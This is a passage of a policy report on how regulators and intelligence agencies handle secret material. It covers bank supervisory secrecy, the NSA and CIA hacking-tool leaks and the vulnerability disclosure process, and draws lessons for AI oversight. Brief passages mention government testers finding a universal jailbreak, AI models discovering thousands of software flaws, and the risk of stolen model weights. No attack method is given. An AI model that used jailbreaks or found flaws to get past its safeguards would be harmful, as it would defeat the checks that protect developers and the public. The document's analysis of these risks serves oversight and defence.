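Confidential supervisory information is what a bank regulator learns or writes when it examines a bank. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, this information "remains the property of the Board", and anyone who holds it needs written permission to disclose it unless the rules provide otherwise. The OCC's current rule lets a bank show such material to its own directors, staff, lawyers and auditors when business requires it, but most other disclosures need approval. A bank therefore may not tell its shareholders the rating it receives.

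Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information* traces the secrecy to three laws. The Freedom of Information Act exempts examination material from public requests. A criminal statute punishes examiners who disclose what they learn, though its text mainly concerns borrowers' names and the collateral for their loans. The agencies have also applied the general law against stealing government property to banks and anyone else who receives the information.

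The theory of ownership is the weakest of the three. Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special* points out that the theory comes from a late-1960s regulation, not a statute. In 2022 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Blaszczak* that a health agency's confidential plans were not "property" under the theft law, which makes it harder to prosecute someone over an examination report.

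In August 2026 the OCC proposed to remove the reference to criminal penalties from its rule, conceding that the reference had discouraged banks from asking for permission to disclose. Under the proposal, the OCC would own material only while the agency held it or restricted its disclosure. A bank's business plan could then be confidential in the OCC's files but not on the bank's own computer. Banks would not need approval to share supervisory information with six kinds of recipient, including affiliates, contractors and possible merger partners, mostly under confidentiality agreements. The FDIC had proposed similar changes in June, but Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) notes that only the OCC would drop the criminal language. The OCC could still refer a case to prosecutors, as Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public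 Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026) explains.

### Three leaks

On 11 February 2025 Microsoft warned the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) about unusual activity in its email. An intruder had been reading staff mailboxes through a service account (a type normally used by software) that had administrator privileges. In April the OCC (2025) told bank chief executives that the stolen material included supervisory information that banks had provided. According to Osterman Research's *Identity security weaknesses at The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), the intruder had taken over the account in May 2023 and could read 103 mailboxes. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* puts the number of emails involved at more than 150,000.

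The agency was slow to recognise the scale of the breach. On 26 February the OCC (2025) announced that it had found "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". Six weeks later it told Congress that the breach was a major incident. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, as Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*. The emails may have included assessments of banks' cyber defences, which would help an attacker choose a target.

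The main failure was in access control. The compromised account had no multi-factor authentication (a second check beyond the password) and could open many people's mail. The OCC's monitoring also missed the intruder, whom Microsoft noticed. The acting comptroller, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any missed internal findings, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025).

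In 2023, an employee of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau emailed confidential records to a personal account, including spreadsheets with the names and transaction-specific account numbers of about 256,000 consumers at one institution. The emails also contained supervisory information about some 45 institutions. The bureau discovered the leak in February and told Congress in March. By the time the press reported it in April, the employee had left and had not confirmed deleting the emails. The bureau said that nobody could use the numbers to get into the consumers' accounts.

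The bureau's controls on outgoing email failed, letting the employee send large files of personal data to a private address. A stronger login would have made no difference, because the employee had permission to see the records.

Rohit Bansal, a former bank examiner at the New York Fed, joined Goldman Sachs in July 2014 and began advising a bank he had once supervised. That year, Jason Gross, a former colleague who still worked at the New York Fed, sent him confidential documents, and Bansal shared some of them at Goldman. Goldman discovered this and reported it to the authorities.

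Both men pleaded guilty to stealing government property, a misdemeanour, and received probation. Goldman, which had benefited from the leak, found it before the New York Fed did. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. The New York Fed had relied on its staff not to pass documents to former colleagues, and its restrictions on later employment did not keep Bansal from working on matters involving the bank he had supervised.

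Since the OCC breach, banks have pressed regulators to copy less of their data. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), from the securities industry group SIFMA, warns that once data leaves a firm, the firm can see little of how others copy, protect or dispose of it. In July 2026 the three agencies agreed that examiners could read highly sensitive documents at the bank, on the bank's systems, or in redacted form. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Coordinated Approach to Protect Highly Sensitive Information* (2026) describes this as a flexible approach in which the method depends on the circumstances of each examination.

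The agencies also promised to tell a bank about a material breach within 72 hours. The 72 hours start only when an agency knows which bank the information concerns and has good reason to believe the information was compromised. In the OCC's case, reaching that point could have taken weeks. Banks must report their own serious incidents to regulators within 36 hours of identifying them.

### Operation Choke Point

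Informal pressure is harder to identify than a leak because supervisors are supposed to tell banks what worries them. A supervisor can use nearly the same words to warn that a customer may be a fraud as to hint that the government dislikes the customer's business.

In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that moved money for fraudulent merchants. The FDIC had already published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk. The list included both Ponzi schemes and legal businesses such as ammunition sales and payday lending (small, short-term loans at high interest). Payday lenders soon complained that examiners were telling banks to drop them.

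Hill quotes internal documents that support the complaint. One FDIC supervisor in Atlanta warned a bank that even with proper controls, "your reputation could suffer" if it worked with a payday lender. Another, in Chicago, wrote that the agency was getting a bank out of the business through "moral persuasion" and that "from a legal perspective we don't have much of a position, if any". The Chicago message is strong evidence of state coercion, because the official was using supervisory influence to get something they doubted the law required.

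In their defence, the officials argue that fraudsters need banks to collect their money, and that banks earn fees from them while consumers bear the losses. In 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by a payment processor's customers. The FDIC's inspector general concluded in 2015 that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the Justice Department's operation, though its list had led some bankers to think the agency wanted them to avoid the merchants on it.

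A second inquiry by the same inspector general was more critical. It examined how the FDIC had pushed banks to stop making loans against customers' expected tax refunds, and found that senior managers had started the policy before fully working out the reasons for it. Together, the two inquiries suggest that a secret campaign against every business on the list is unlikely, but they support the narrower charge that officials forced banks to drop particular lawful products without making a rule.

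Payday lenders sued the regulators in 2014. A judge refused to order a stop to the alleged pressure while the case was pending, and the FDIC settled in 2019 without paying damages. The agency said that threats and coercion to cut off lawful businesses "have no place at the FDIC".

### *NRA v. Vullo*

The most important court case on this kind of pressure involved New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also receive the state's AI incident reports. In 2017 the department began investigating insurance policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights group. Some of the policies covered people who shot someone intentionally, and New York law does not allow such coverage.

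In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, Maria Vullo, the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, then met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London and told them she would be less interested in Lloyd's other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. In April she advised banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's told its underwriters to end all insurance related to the NRA, according to Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2025), and later paid a $5 million penalty over the policies.

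The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NRA in May 2024. Vullo was free to criticise the group and to punish insurers for illegal policies, but she could not threaten companies to suppress the NRA's speech. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

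The Court had to assume that the NRA's account was true, and no trial has tested it. Vullo's defence is that she enforced the law against illegal insurance policies, and the insurers admitted violations. The case then returned to the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which in July 2025 gave her qualified immunity. This protects officials from paying damages unless the law clearly prohibited their conduct at the time. The appeals court cited a "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing a valid law against the NRA's business partners and infringing the NRA's own rights, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). On 23 February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

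Eight years after the alleged meeting, the NRA had therefore established the rule but won no damages. An official who did the same thing now would find it harder to claim that the law was unclear. But the ruling protects speech, so it would not have helped a payday lender whose bank dropped it because an examiner disapproved of expensive loans.

### Ending "reputation risk"

Vullo's guidance and the FDIC's warnings both relied on reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank. Hill found almost no basis for the term in general banking statutes. Supervisors had developed it in their handbooks, where they told examiners to consider the views of many groups, including regulators themselves. An examiner who disliked a bank's customer could therefore treat that dislike as a risk to the bank.

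The OCC and FDIC stopped examining banks for reputation risk in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. In April 2026 the OCC and FDIC made the change binding through FDIC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), a joint rule that took effect on 9 June. The two agencies may no longer criticise or penalise a bank for reputation risk. The rule also restricts pressure on banks over customers' political views, protected speech or lawful businesses that officials disfavour for political reasons. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February.

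The OCC and FDIC argue that reputation risk has not helped predict bank failures and has made examinations more subjective, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). Hill's earlier research likewise found that reputation risk usually added little to an examiner's other grounds for concern. The best objection is that banks depend on confidence. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023 after alarm spread among them. But supervisors can address that danger directly by checking whether a bank has enough cash and how quickly its depositors might leave.

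A later administration could repeal the rule, so Hill wants Congress to write it into law. Examiners could also still express the same disapproval through the management rating. Banks may face pressure in the opposite direction too. An executive order of August 2025 directed regulators to look for banks that had closed accounts for political or religious reasons and to consider fines. A bank that fears a fine might now keep a customer it has good reason to drop.

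### When secrecy hides the pressure

In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent letters telling some banks to "pause" or not expand their work with crypto-assets. Hagerty (2026), a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to regulators that labeling the letters confidential supervisory information had effectively stopped the banks from publishing them and made it harder for the banks to take legal action or alert Congress. Crypto companies could see that banks were turning them away but had little proof of the reason.

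The FDIC had good reason to be cautious about small banks moving quickly into crypto. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Silvergate Bank, which relied heavily on crypto customers, announced its closure the following March. But the agency's letters to banks became public only after a research firm hired by the crypto exchange Coinbase sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Until then, outsiders could not judge whether the agency was slowing individual banks for good reasons or imposing an unwritten ban.

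The secrecy rule protects a bank from a run and from competitors. But a bank under improper pressure has to ask permission to reveal it, often from the agency that applied the pressure. The bank's customer, who has the strongest reason to complain, may learn only that the account is closed. The rule also hurts honest supervisors, because they can't publish the file that would show why they acted. Hill thinks persistent rumours of political pressure are damaging in themselves, because the public's trust in banks depends partly on its trust in their supervisors.

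Secrecy can also hide weak supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings on its safety and soundness. Depositors and shareholders learned this from a Federal Reserve review the next month. Publishing the findings earlier might have caused the run sooner, but it might also have forced the bank to fix its problems while they were smaller.

The reforms proposed in 2026 would solve only part of this. Most of the OCC's six exceptions would help banks do business, but one would let banks give information to trade associations, which may use it to argue for fairer supervision. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) notes that each collection of information by an association could last no more than three months. None of the six exceptions covers Congress or the press, and a bank could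 give information to most other federal agencies only if the agency had demanded it and the OCC did not object.

Hagerty wants banks to be free to show the material in confidence to the treasury secretary and members of Congress. This would make it harder for officials to hide a campaign against an industry, but a politician could leak one bank's troubles to help a donor. A narrower exception might work better, one that lifted secrecy from an official's demand but not from the bank's financial details. A bank could then show the demand to an inspector general, a named congressional committee or a judge without the supervisor's consent and without starting a run.

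### Who can help a bank or its customer

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within the government, can read an agency's secret files. The FDIC's inspector general publicly reported in October 2023 that the agency had asked banks to pause crypto work without setting a timetable for its reviews. The agency's letters to the banks became public more than a year later.

Auditors can also find mission creep. Treasury OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes an audit of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions and gives other agencies access to them. The network had not documented or periodically reassessed why agencies needed the data in bulk, and several agencies had no signed agreement governing their access. The network accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations.

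But audits can miss serious weaknesses. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) records that the agency's security programme earned the second-highest of five ratings in the inspector general's audit for fiscal 2025, the year the agency discovered the email breach. Inspectors general can only recommend changes. The president can also remove many inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

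A bank that disagrees with an examiner can appeal within the agency. Since 1994, federal law has required that the person who hears the appeal not report to the official who made the decision. At the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank can go to an ombudsman, who reports directly to the comptroller and normally answers within 45 days. The ombudsman asks the bank about retaliation after the decision and again after the next examination.

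Hardly any banks use this process. In 2024 the OCC supervised 1,040 institutions and its ombudsman received 11 appeals, according to the OCC's *Bank Appeals Process* (2026). The ombudsman apparently upheld the examiners in ten cases and reached a split decision in the other. The OCC worries that banks may doubt the process is fair or fear damaging their relationship with examiners, and it has proposed to make appeals more independent. Banks also need a decision to appeal against, so if an examiner merely suggests by telephone that a bank should reconsider a customer, there may be nothing to appeal.

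Unlike an ombudsman, a court can award damages and force an agency to produce documents. But the payday lenders' lawsuit took five years, and the NRA's claim against Vullo lasted longer. Banks have even less reason to sue than their customers, since the same agency will examine them again next year. An ombudsman is therefore more useful when a bank disputes a rating, and a lawsuit or public investigation is more useful when an agency campaigns against a whole industry.

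### A narrower kind of secret in Europe

EU law gives financial supervisors less freedom to call everything confidential. Ewald Baumeister lost money when Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm, turned out to be running a pyramid scheme. He asked BaFin, the German regulator, for documents from its files, and it refused.

In *Baumeister* (2018), the Court of Justice held that information in a supervisor's files is confidential only if it is not already public and its disclosure is likely to harm the company that supplied it, someone else, or the working of the supervisory system. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the company shows that they are still commercially important. Authorities may keep other material, such as their methods of supervision, secret for longer.

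The judgment would not have automatically made the FDIC's crypto letters public, because a supervisor such as BaFin could still argue that publication would harm supervision. But the supervisor must give a reason for secrecy that is connected to the information itself. American courts have read the banking exemption in the Freedom of Information Act very broadly. The OCC's 2026 proposal would move slightly towards the European approach by presuming that records can be released after 25 years, five times the European period for business secrets.

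The European duty of secrecy also binds the authorities and their staff. Under it, a bank that complains about its supervisor is not disclosing the supervisor's property. Since 2020 the European Central Bank has published the extra capital it requires of individual large banks, which suggests that some supervisory conclusions can be public without frightening depositors. *Baumeister* concerned investment firms, so it does not settle what the AI Office must disclose. But a journalist or researcher could ask a court to apply its reasoning to the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

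### Where the comparison with AI fails

Old bank secrets are usually harmless. A depositor would learn almost nothing from a bank's 1999 rating, so releasing records after five or 25 years makes sense. But a transcript that explains how to make a dangerous virus could be just as harmful in 25 years. Time limits on secrecy would suit letters between officials and AI developers much better than the results of biological tests.

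Governments can also limit the damage from a bank run, because deposit insurance repays most customers and the authorities can sell the failed bank to another bank. Nobody can insure the public against a stolen model in this way. AI overseers therefore have a reason to avoid collecting model weights and working jailbreaks where possible, and to keep any they do hold more secret than bank examination reports.

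Bank supervisors oversee thousands of institutions, so a bank can compare its treatment with that of similar banks. A frontier developer has few others to compare itself with, and officials will easily remember one that appeals a decision. But a large developer has more public influence than a small-town bank and may find it easier to resist informal pressure.

AI developers also face no general equivalent of the American rule that stops banks from disclosing what their supervisors tell them. Anthropic could publish its account of the June 2026 order against its models, whereas a bank that received a similar demand in a supervisory letter would have needed permission to do so. The classified American testing process could prevent developers from publishing such accounts, because the laws against disclosing classified information are much stronger than the banking agencies' claim to own their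 examination reports.

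## American agencies lose their own hacking tools

Anyone who leaks classified American information risks decades in prison. Even so, outsiders published hacking tools from the NSA in 2016 and 2017, and WikiLeaks published documents about similar tools from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 2017.

The most valuable hacking tools depend on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. An agency that finds one can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break into a computer. To keep the exploit working, the agency has to hide the flaw from the maker, which leaves everyone who runs the software exposed, including the agency's own government.

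### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing and auctioning tools from the "Equation Group", a hacking team that researchers widely believe belongs to the NSA. An early release included an exploit for Cisco's firewalls, which someone adapted to work on newer versions, according to De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*. How the group got the files is still not public. Two weeks after the first release, the FBI arrested an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, and found a huge quantity of classified material at his home, but prosecutors never publicly connected him with the group.

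The most damaging tool was EternalBlue. It exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and an attacker could use it to take over a computer without the user clicking on anything. The NSA had reportedly used it for five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*

In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers published screenshots to prove that they had the NSA's Windows tools. Microsoft cancelled its monthly security update in February, and on 14 March it patched the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. The group published EternalBlue and other Windows exploits on 14 April. *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017) reported the alarm among hackers, but Microsoft said late that night that it had already patched the flaws.

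The NSA seems to have made the patch possible. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that the agency warned Microsoft after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Russo, who partly inferred the sequence of events, argues that the January screenshots alerted the agency. The NSA did not respond to questions from Fortune (2017), so outsiders cannot tell whether it warned Microsoft as soon as it suspected a theft or waited for the screenshots. The agency also did not warn the public, and a critic quoted by the Post complained that no senior official had told people how serious the flaw was.

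### What the leak cost

WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The ransomware encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread between computers by itself. It infected more than 300,000 computers, and estimates of losses run as high as $4 billion. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts, and the National Audit Office reported an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

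NotPetya followed on 27 June. Attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the two governments identified them as Russian military. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. It spread using two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords stolen from the computers it infected. It cost Maersk, Merck and FedEx hundreds of millions of dollars each. Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The leak does not account for all of that damage, because the stolen passwords let NotPetya infect computers that already had Microsoft's patch.

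Most of WannaCry's victims could have protected themselves. The security company Tripwire pointed out that patches for every supported version of Windows had been available for two months, and Kaspersky estimated that about 98% of the infected computers ran Windows 7, one of the supported versions. Microsoft had written a patch for older systems such as Windows XP at about the same time but did not make it public until the attack had begun. Before WannaCry, more than 400,000 computers had already been infected with another of the leaked tools, according to Check Point Research's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017).

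emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite* repeats a question about what would have happened if the group had published the exploits before Microsoft had a patch. Careful administrators would then have been as exposed as careless ones while Microsoft worked on a fix. The NSA's warning probably prevented a good deal of harm, though nobody can measure how much.

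### The CIA's Vault 7 files

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which it called "Vault 7". Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had fallen out with colleagues and managers at the agency, had copied the files in spring 2016. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal review, called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. It estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range was so wide because the network kept too little record of what its users did.

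Schulte's first jury could not agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him under the Espionage Act in July 2022, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, partly for child pornography offences. According to RCFP, a press-freedom group, this was the longest sentence yet for leaking defence secrets in a case that did not involve traditional spying for a foreign state.

The reviewers found that security in the hacking unit had become "woefully lax":

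- Users shared administrator passwords.
- Nobody had installed software to monitor users' activity, and the server logs were inadequate.
- The unit had no effective controls on removable drives.
- It did not keep most of its sensitive cyber weapons in separate compartments, so staff could reach tools they did not need.
- Old data remained available to users indefinitely.

The network had nevertheless passed the CIA's certification and met all its requirements. No single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure, so no one was accountable. The CIA learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. If the thief had instead given the files to a foreign state, the reviewers wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The bank regulator whose email an intruder read for almost two years also learned of the breach from someone else.

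The finished versions of the tools were in a better-protected folder called "Gold", and the reviewers concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. The folder was also harder to copy because it was several terabytes in size.

A former senior CIA official called the leak a "digital Pearl Harbor" at Schulte's trial, while Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) judged it largely inconsequential because most of the files were manuals for old tools. The two views are partly compatible. WikiLeaks released only limited source code, so it gave criminals less to reuse than the Shadow Brokers did, but a foreign target could have used the manuals to recognise a CIA break-in.

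The public knows about the failings only because the review became evidence in a court case. Sen. Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, then got a redacted copy from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

### How the government decides which flaws to keep

American agencies are supposed to bring new flaws to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where they decide together whether to tell the maker. "Equities" are the interests each agency has in a flaw.

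The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had long known about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied the report and revealed the process to show that the government leaned towards disclosure. But agencies had not followed the rules between 2010 and 2013, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, said that in those years the NSA had internally reviewed the software flaws it knew about. If the agency did use EternalBlue for five years, it started during that period.

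The Trump administration published a new charter in November 2017, in response to demands that had grown after the Shadow Brokers leak, as Dark Reading (2017) reported. The board's members include the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, which may want to use a flaw, and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and State, which have more reason to want it fixed. The NSA also runs the secretariat. A flaw goes through these steps:

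1. An agency that finds a new flaw sends the secretariat a description and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies disagree, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw tells the maker, where possible within seven business days.
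5. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw.

Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, the board can also compromise by telling selected organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or by limiting how agencies use it. The charter's default is to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, police or national security work.

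The board weighs four groups of criteria. Defensive criteria include how widely people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw. Operational criteria cover the flaw's value to spies, soldiers and police. The other two groups cover the government's relations with companies and with foreign partners. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that anyone can apply the defensive criteria reliably, because even Microsoft has trouble finding out how many medical devices or bank machines contain a piece of its code.

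Some flaws never reach a vote. The original charter exempted flaws that agencies bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, though agencies still had to report the flaws' existence to the board's chair. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. An agency that wants to avoid the board therefore has a reason to buy flaws instead of looking for them itself.

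### What is known of the results

The government has said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The first official count, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, came out in January 2025. It states that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including 29 new submissions and 10 that the board had looked at in earlier years. It does not give the number kept secret. The law also requires reporting how many disclosed flaws were later patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect that number.

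If the 90% figure held for new submissions that year, the board disclosed 29 flaws and kept only about three. But the percentage doesn't measure severity, and the board could disclose nine minor flaws while keeping one as dangerous as EternalBlue. Wyden's office complained that the public also doesn't know how often agencies with an interest in hacking outvote those with an interest in defence.

Congress has written only the reporting duty into law. Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, objected in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that "this is policy not law", so any administration could change it at will.

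### Whether to keep any flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the charter, had previously run the NSA's main hacking unit. In a statement reproduced by Sauter (2017) in *Document*, he argued that agencies need some exploits to identify foreign hackers, collect evidence and gather intelligence. He compared disclosing every flaw to "unilateral disarmament", because other states would keep theirs secret. He also thought American disclosures were unlikely to fix the particular flaws that adversaries use.

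That last point depends on how often two groups find the same flaw. In 2017 researchers at RAND estimated that outsiders discover about 6% of the flaws in a secret stock each year, while a team that included the security expert Bruce Schneier estimated 15% to 20%. Over five years, the period for which the NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a steady 6% gives a 27% chance that someone else finds a given flaw, and 15% gives a 56% chance. Keeping an important flaw for a short time looks defensible at the lower rate but harder to justify at the higher one.

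Rediscovery is only one reason to disclose a flaw. The Shadow Brokers got the Windows flaw without having to find it themselves, and an agency can also expose a tool by using it. Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used a version of an NSA tool five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, possibly after capturing it during an American attack. The agency that keeps a flaw secret gets the intelligence, while hospitals and shipping companies bear most of the risk and have no seat on the board.

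Joyce is probably right that a government with no exploits would lose intelligence it could not easily replace. But his argument assumes that the government can guard the flaws as carefully as an army guards its weapons, and the NSA and the CIA had both failed to do so before he made that argument.

### Flaws that AI finds

Through most of 2025, outsiders reported AI-discovered flaws only in single or double digits, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then found more than 500 in open-source software, and the company says Mythos has found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and browser. A board that disclosed 39 flaws in a year cannot debate thousands one by one, which is why Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process has to change.

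AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because a rival's model can probably find the same flaws as an agency's own. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) expects faster discovery to leave governments with fewer usable flaws. Private researchers are giving software makers less time to fix flaws before disclosing them. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, will cut its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts doubt the American government's new clearinghouse for flaws can do all that officials promise.

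An AI overseer could acquire zero-days without looking for them. Suppose the NSA tests a developer's unreleased model on a copy of a popular browser, and the model finds a previously unknown security flaw. The charter covers flaws that the government learns of, so this one should go to the board. But the agency might argue that its confidentiality agreement with the developer exempts the flaw, even if the developer would be happy to see it fixed. Testing agreements could prevent this by requiring the overseer to tell the browser's maker promptly. Without that requirement, the same agency would be running the test, managing the board's paperwork and perhaps hoping to use the flaw.

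Early notice also works for jailbreaks, where the AI developer is in Microsoft's position. When government testers told Anthropic about a universal jailbreak, the company rebuilt its safeguards, which made the testers' notes less useful to a thief. Overseers such as Britain's AISI have no hacking operations of their own, so they have less reason to delay. They could also plan whom to warn if each kind of material gets out, which the CIA's hacking unit had not done. For some material, a warning would achieve little. No vendor can patch a correct answer about how to make a pathogen, so an overseer can only keep fewer copies and protect them better.

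A stolen model is an even harder problem. Microsoft could release a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and the tool became less useful with each computer that was patched. An AI developer can change the model on its own servers but not the thief's copy, which could keep finding new flaws after software makers had fixed the old ones. Aspen Digital describes a similar situation with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that a researcher has already used to discover new vulnerabilities. A stolen model would eventually fall behind newer ones, and defenders with better models could find many of the same flaws first, but they would still have to install the patches faster than WannaCry's victims did.

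A model's size would not necessarily protect it from theft either. A trillion weights can fit in one terabyte, and the CIA's reviewers thought Schulte might have taken as much as 34 terabytes.

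## Surveillance agencies under outside review

The NSA and the CIA failed to protect their hacking tools, but judges, auditors and legislators check how they and the FBI use Americans' private messages. Most of these checks exist because of abuses the Senate uncovered in the 1970s.

A committee led by Senator Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters. Telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessor copies of international telegrams since 1945. The FBI had bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms and sent him a recording. An anonymous letter came with it, which he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

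The NSA's watch list was a case of mission creep. In the early 1960s it covered Americans who travelled to Cuba. By the end of the decade the NSA was also using it to pick out the messages of civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. No judge approved any of this. Congress responded by setting up permanent intelligence committees and passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created a special court to approve national security wiretaps inside the United States.

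### How Section 702 works

Congress added Section 702 to the act in 2008. It let the agencies collect foreigners' communications from American phone and internet companies if a judge had approved the rules for choosing targets, without asking the judge about each one. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, compared with 606 under the parts of the act that require a court order for each target.

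Suppose the NSA is interested in an arms dealer in Istanbul who uses an American email service:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of intelligence the agencies may collect. The approved subjects are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and drug trafficking.
2. An NSA analyst writes down why the dealer is probably a foreigner abroad who has information on one of these subjects, and enters the dealer's email address.
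3. The email company hands over the dealer's messages. If the dealer has written to a dentist in Ohio, the agencies get that message too, which they call incidental collection. They may not target the dealer as a pretext for reading the dentist's mail.
4. "Minimization" rules limit how long the agencies keep the message and who may see the dentist's name. The NSA must generally delete messages it has not reviewed after five years.
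5. An analyst may search the database for the dentist's name only with specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence.

The agencies do not need a warrant for any of these steps. The main outside check is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). The chief justice picks its judges from the ordinary federal courts. Each year the FISC reviews the rules on targeting, minimization and searching, and how well the agencies have followed them. It can refuse approval or demand changes. In February 2025 it rejected the government's first application to collect intelligence on drug trafficking, because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter legal standard for information about Americans. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved them in April.

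### The FBI's improper searches

The FBI receives only a small part of the collection, covering about 3% of targets in 2025, but its staff repeatedly broke the rules for searching it. A FISC opinion from April 2022, which the government published in May 2023, described more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department lawyers found enough evidence of a foreign connection for only eight of the search terms. A later opinion described searches for a US senator and for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

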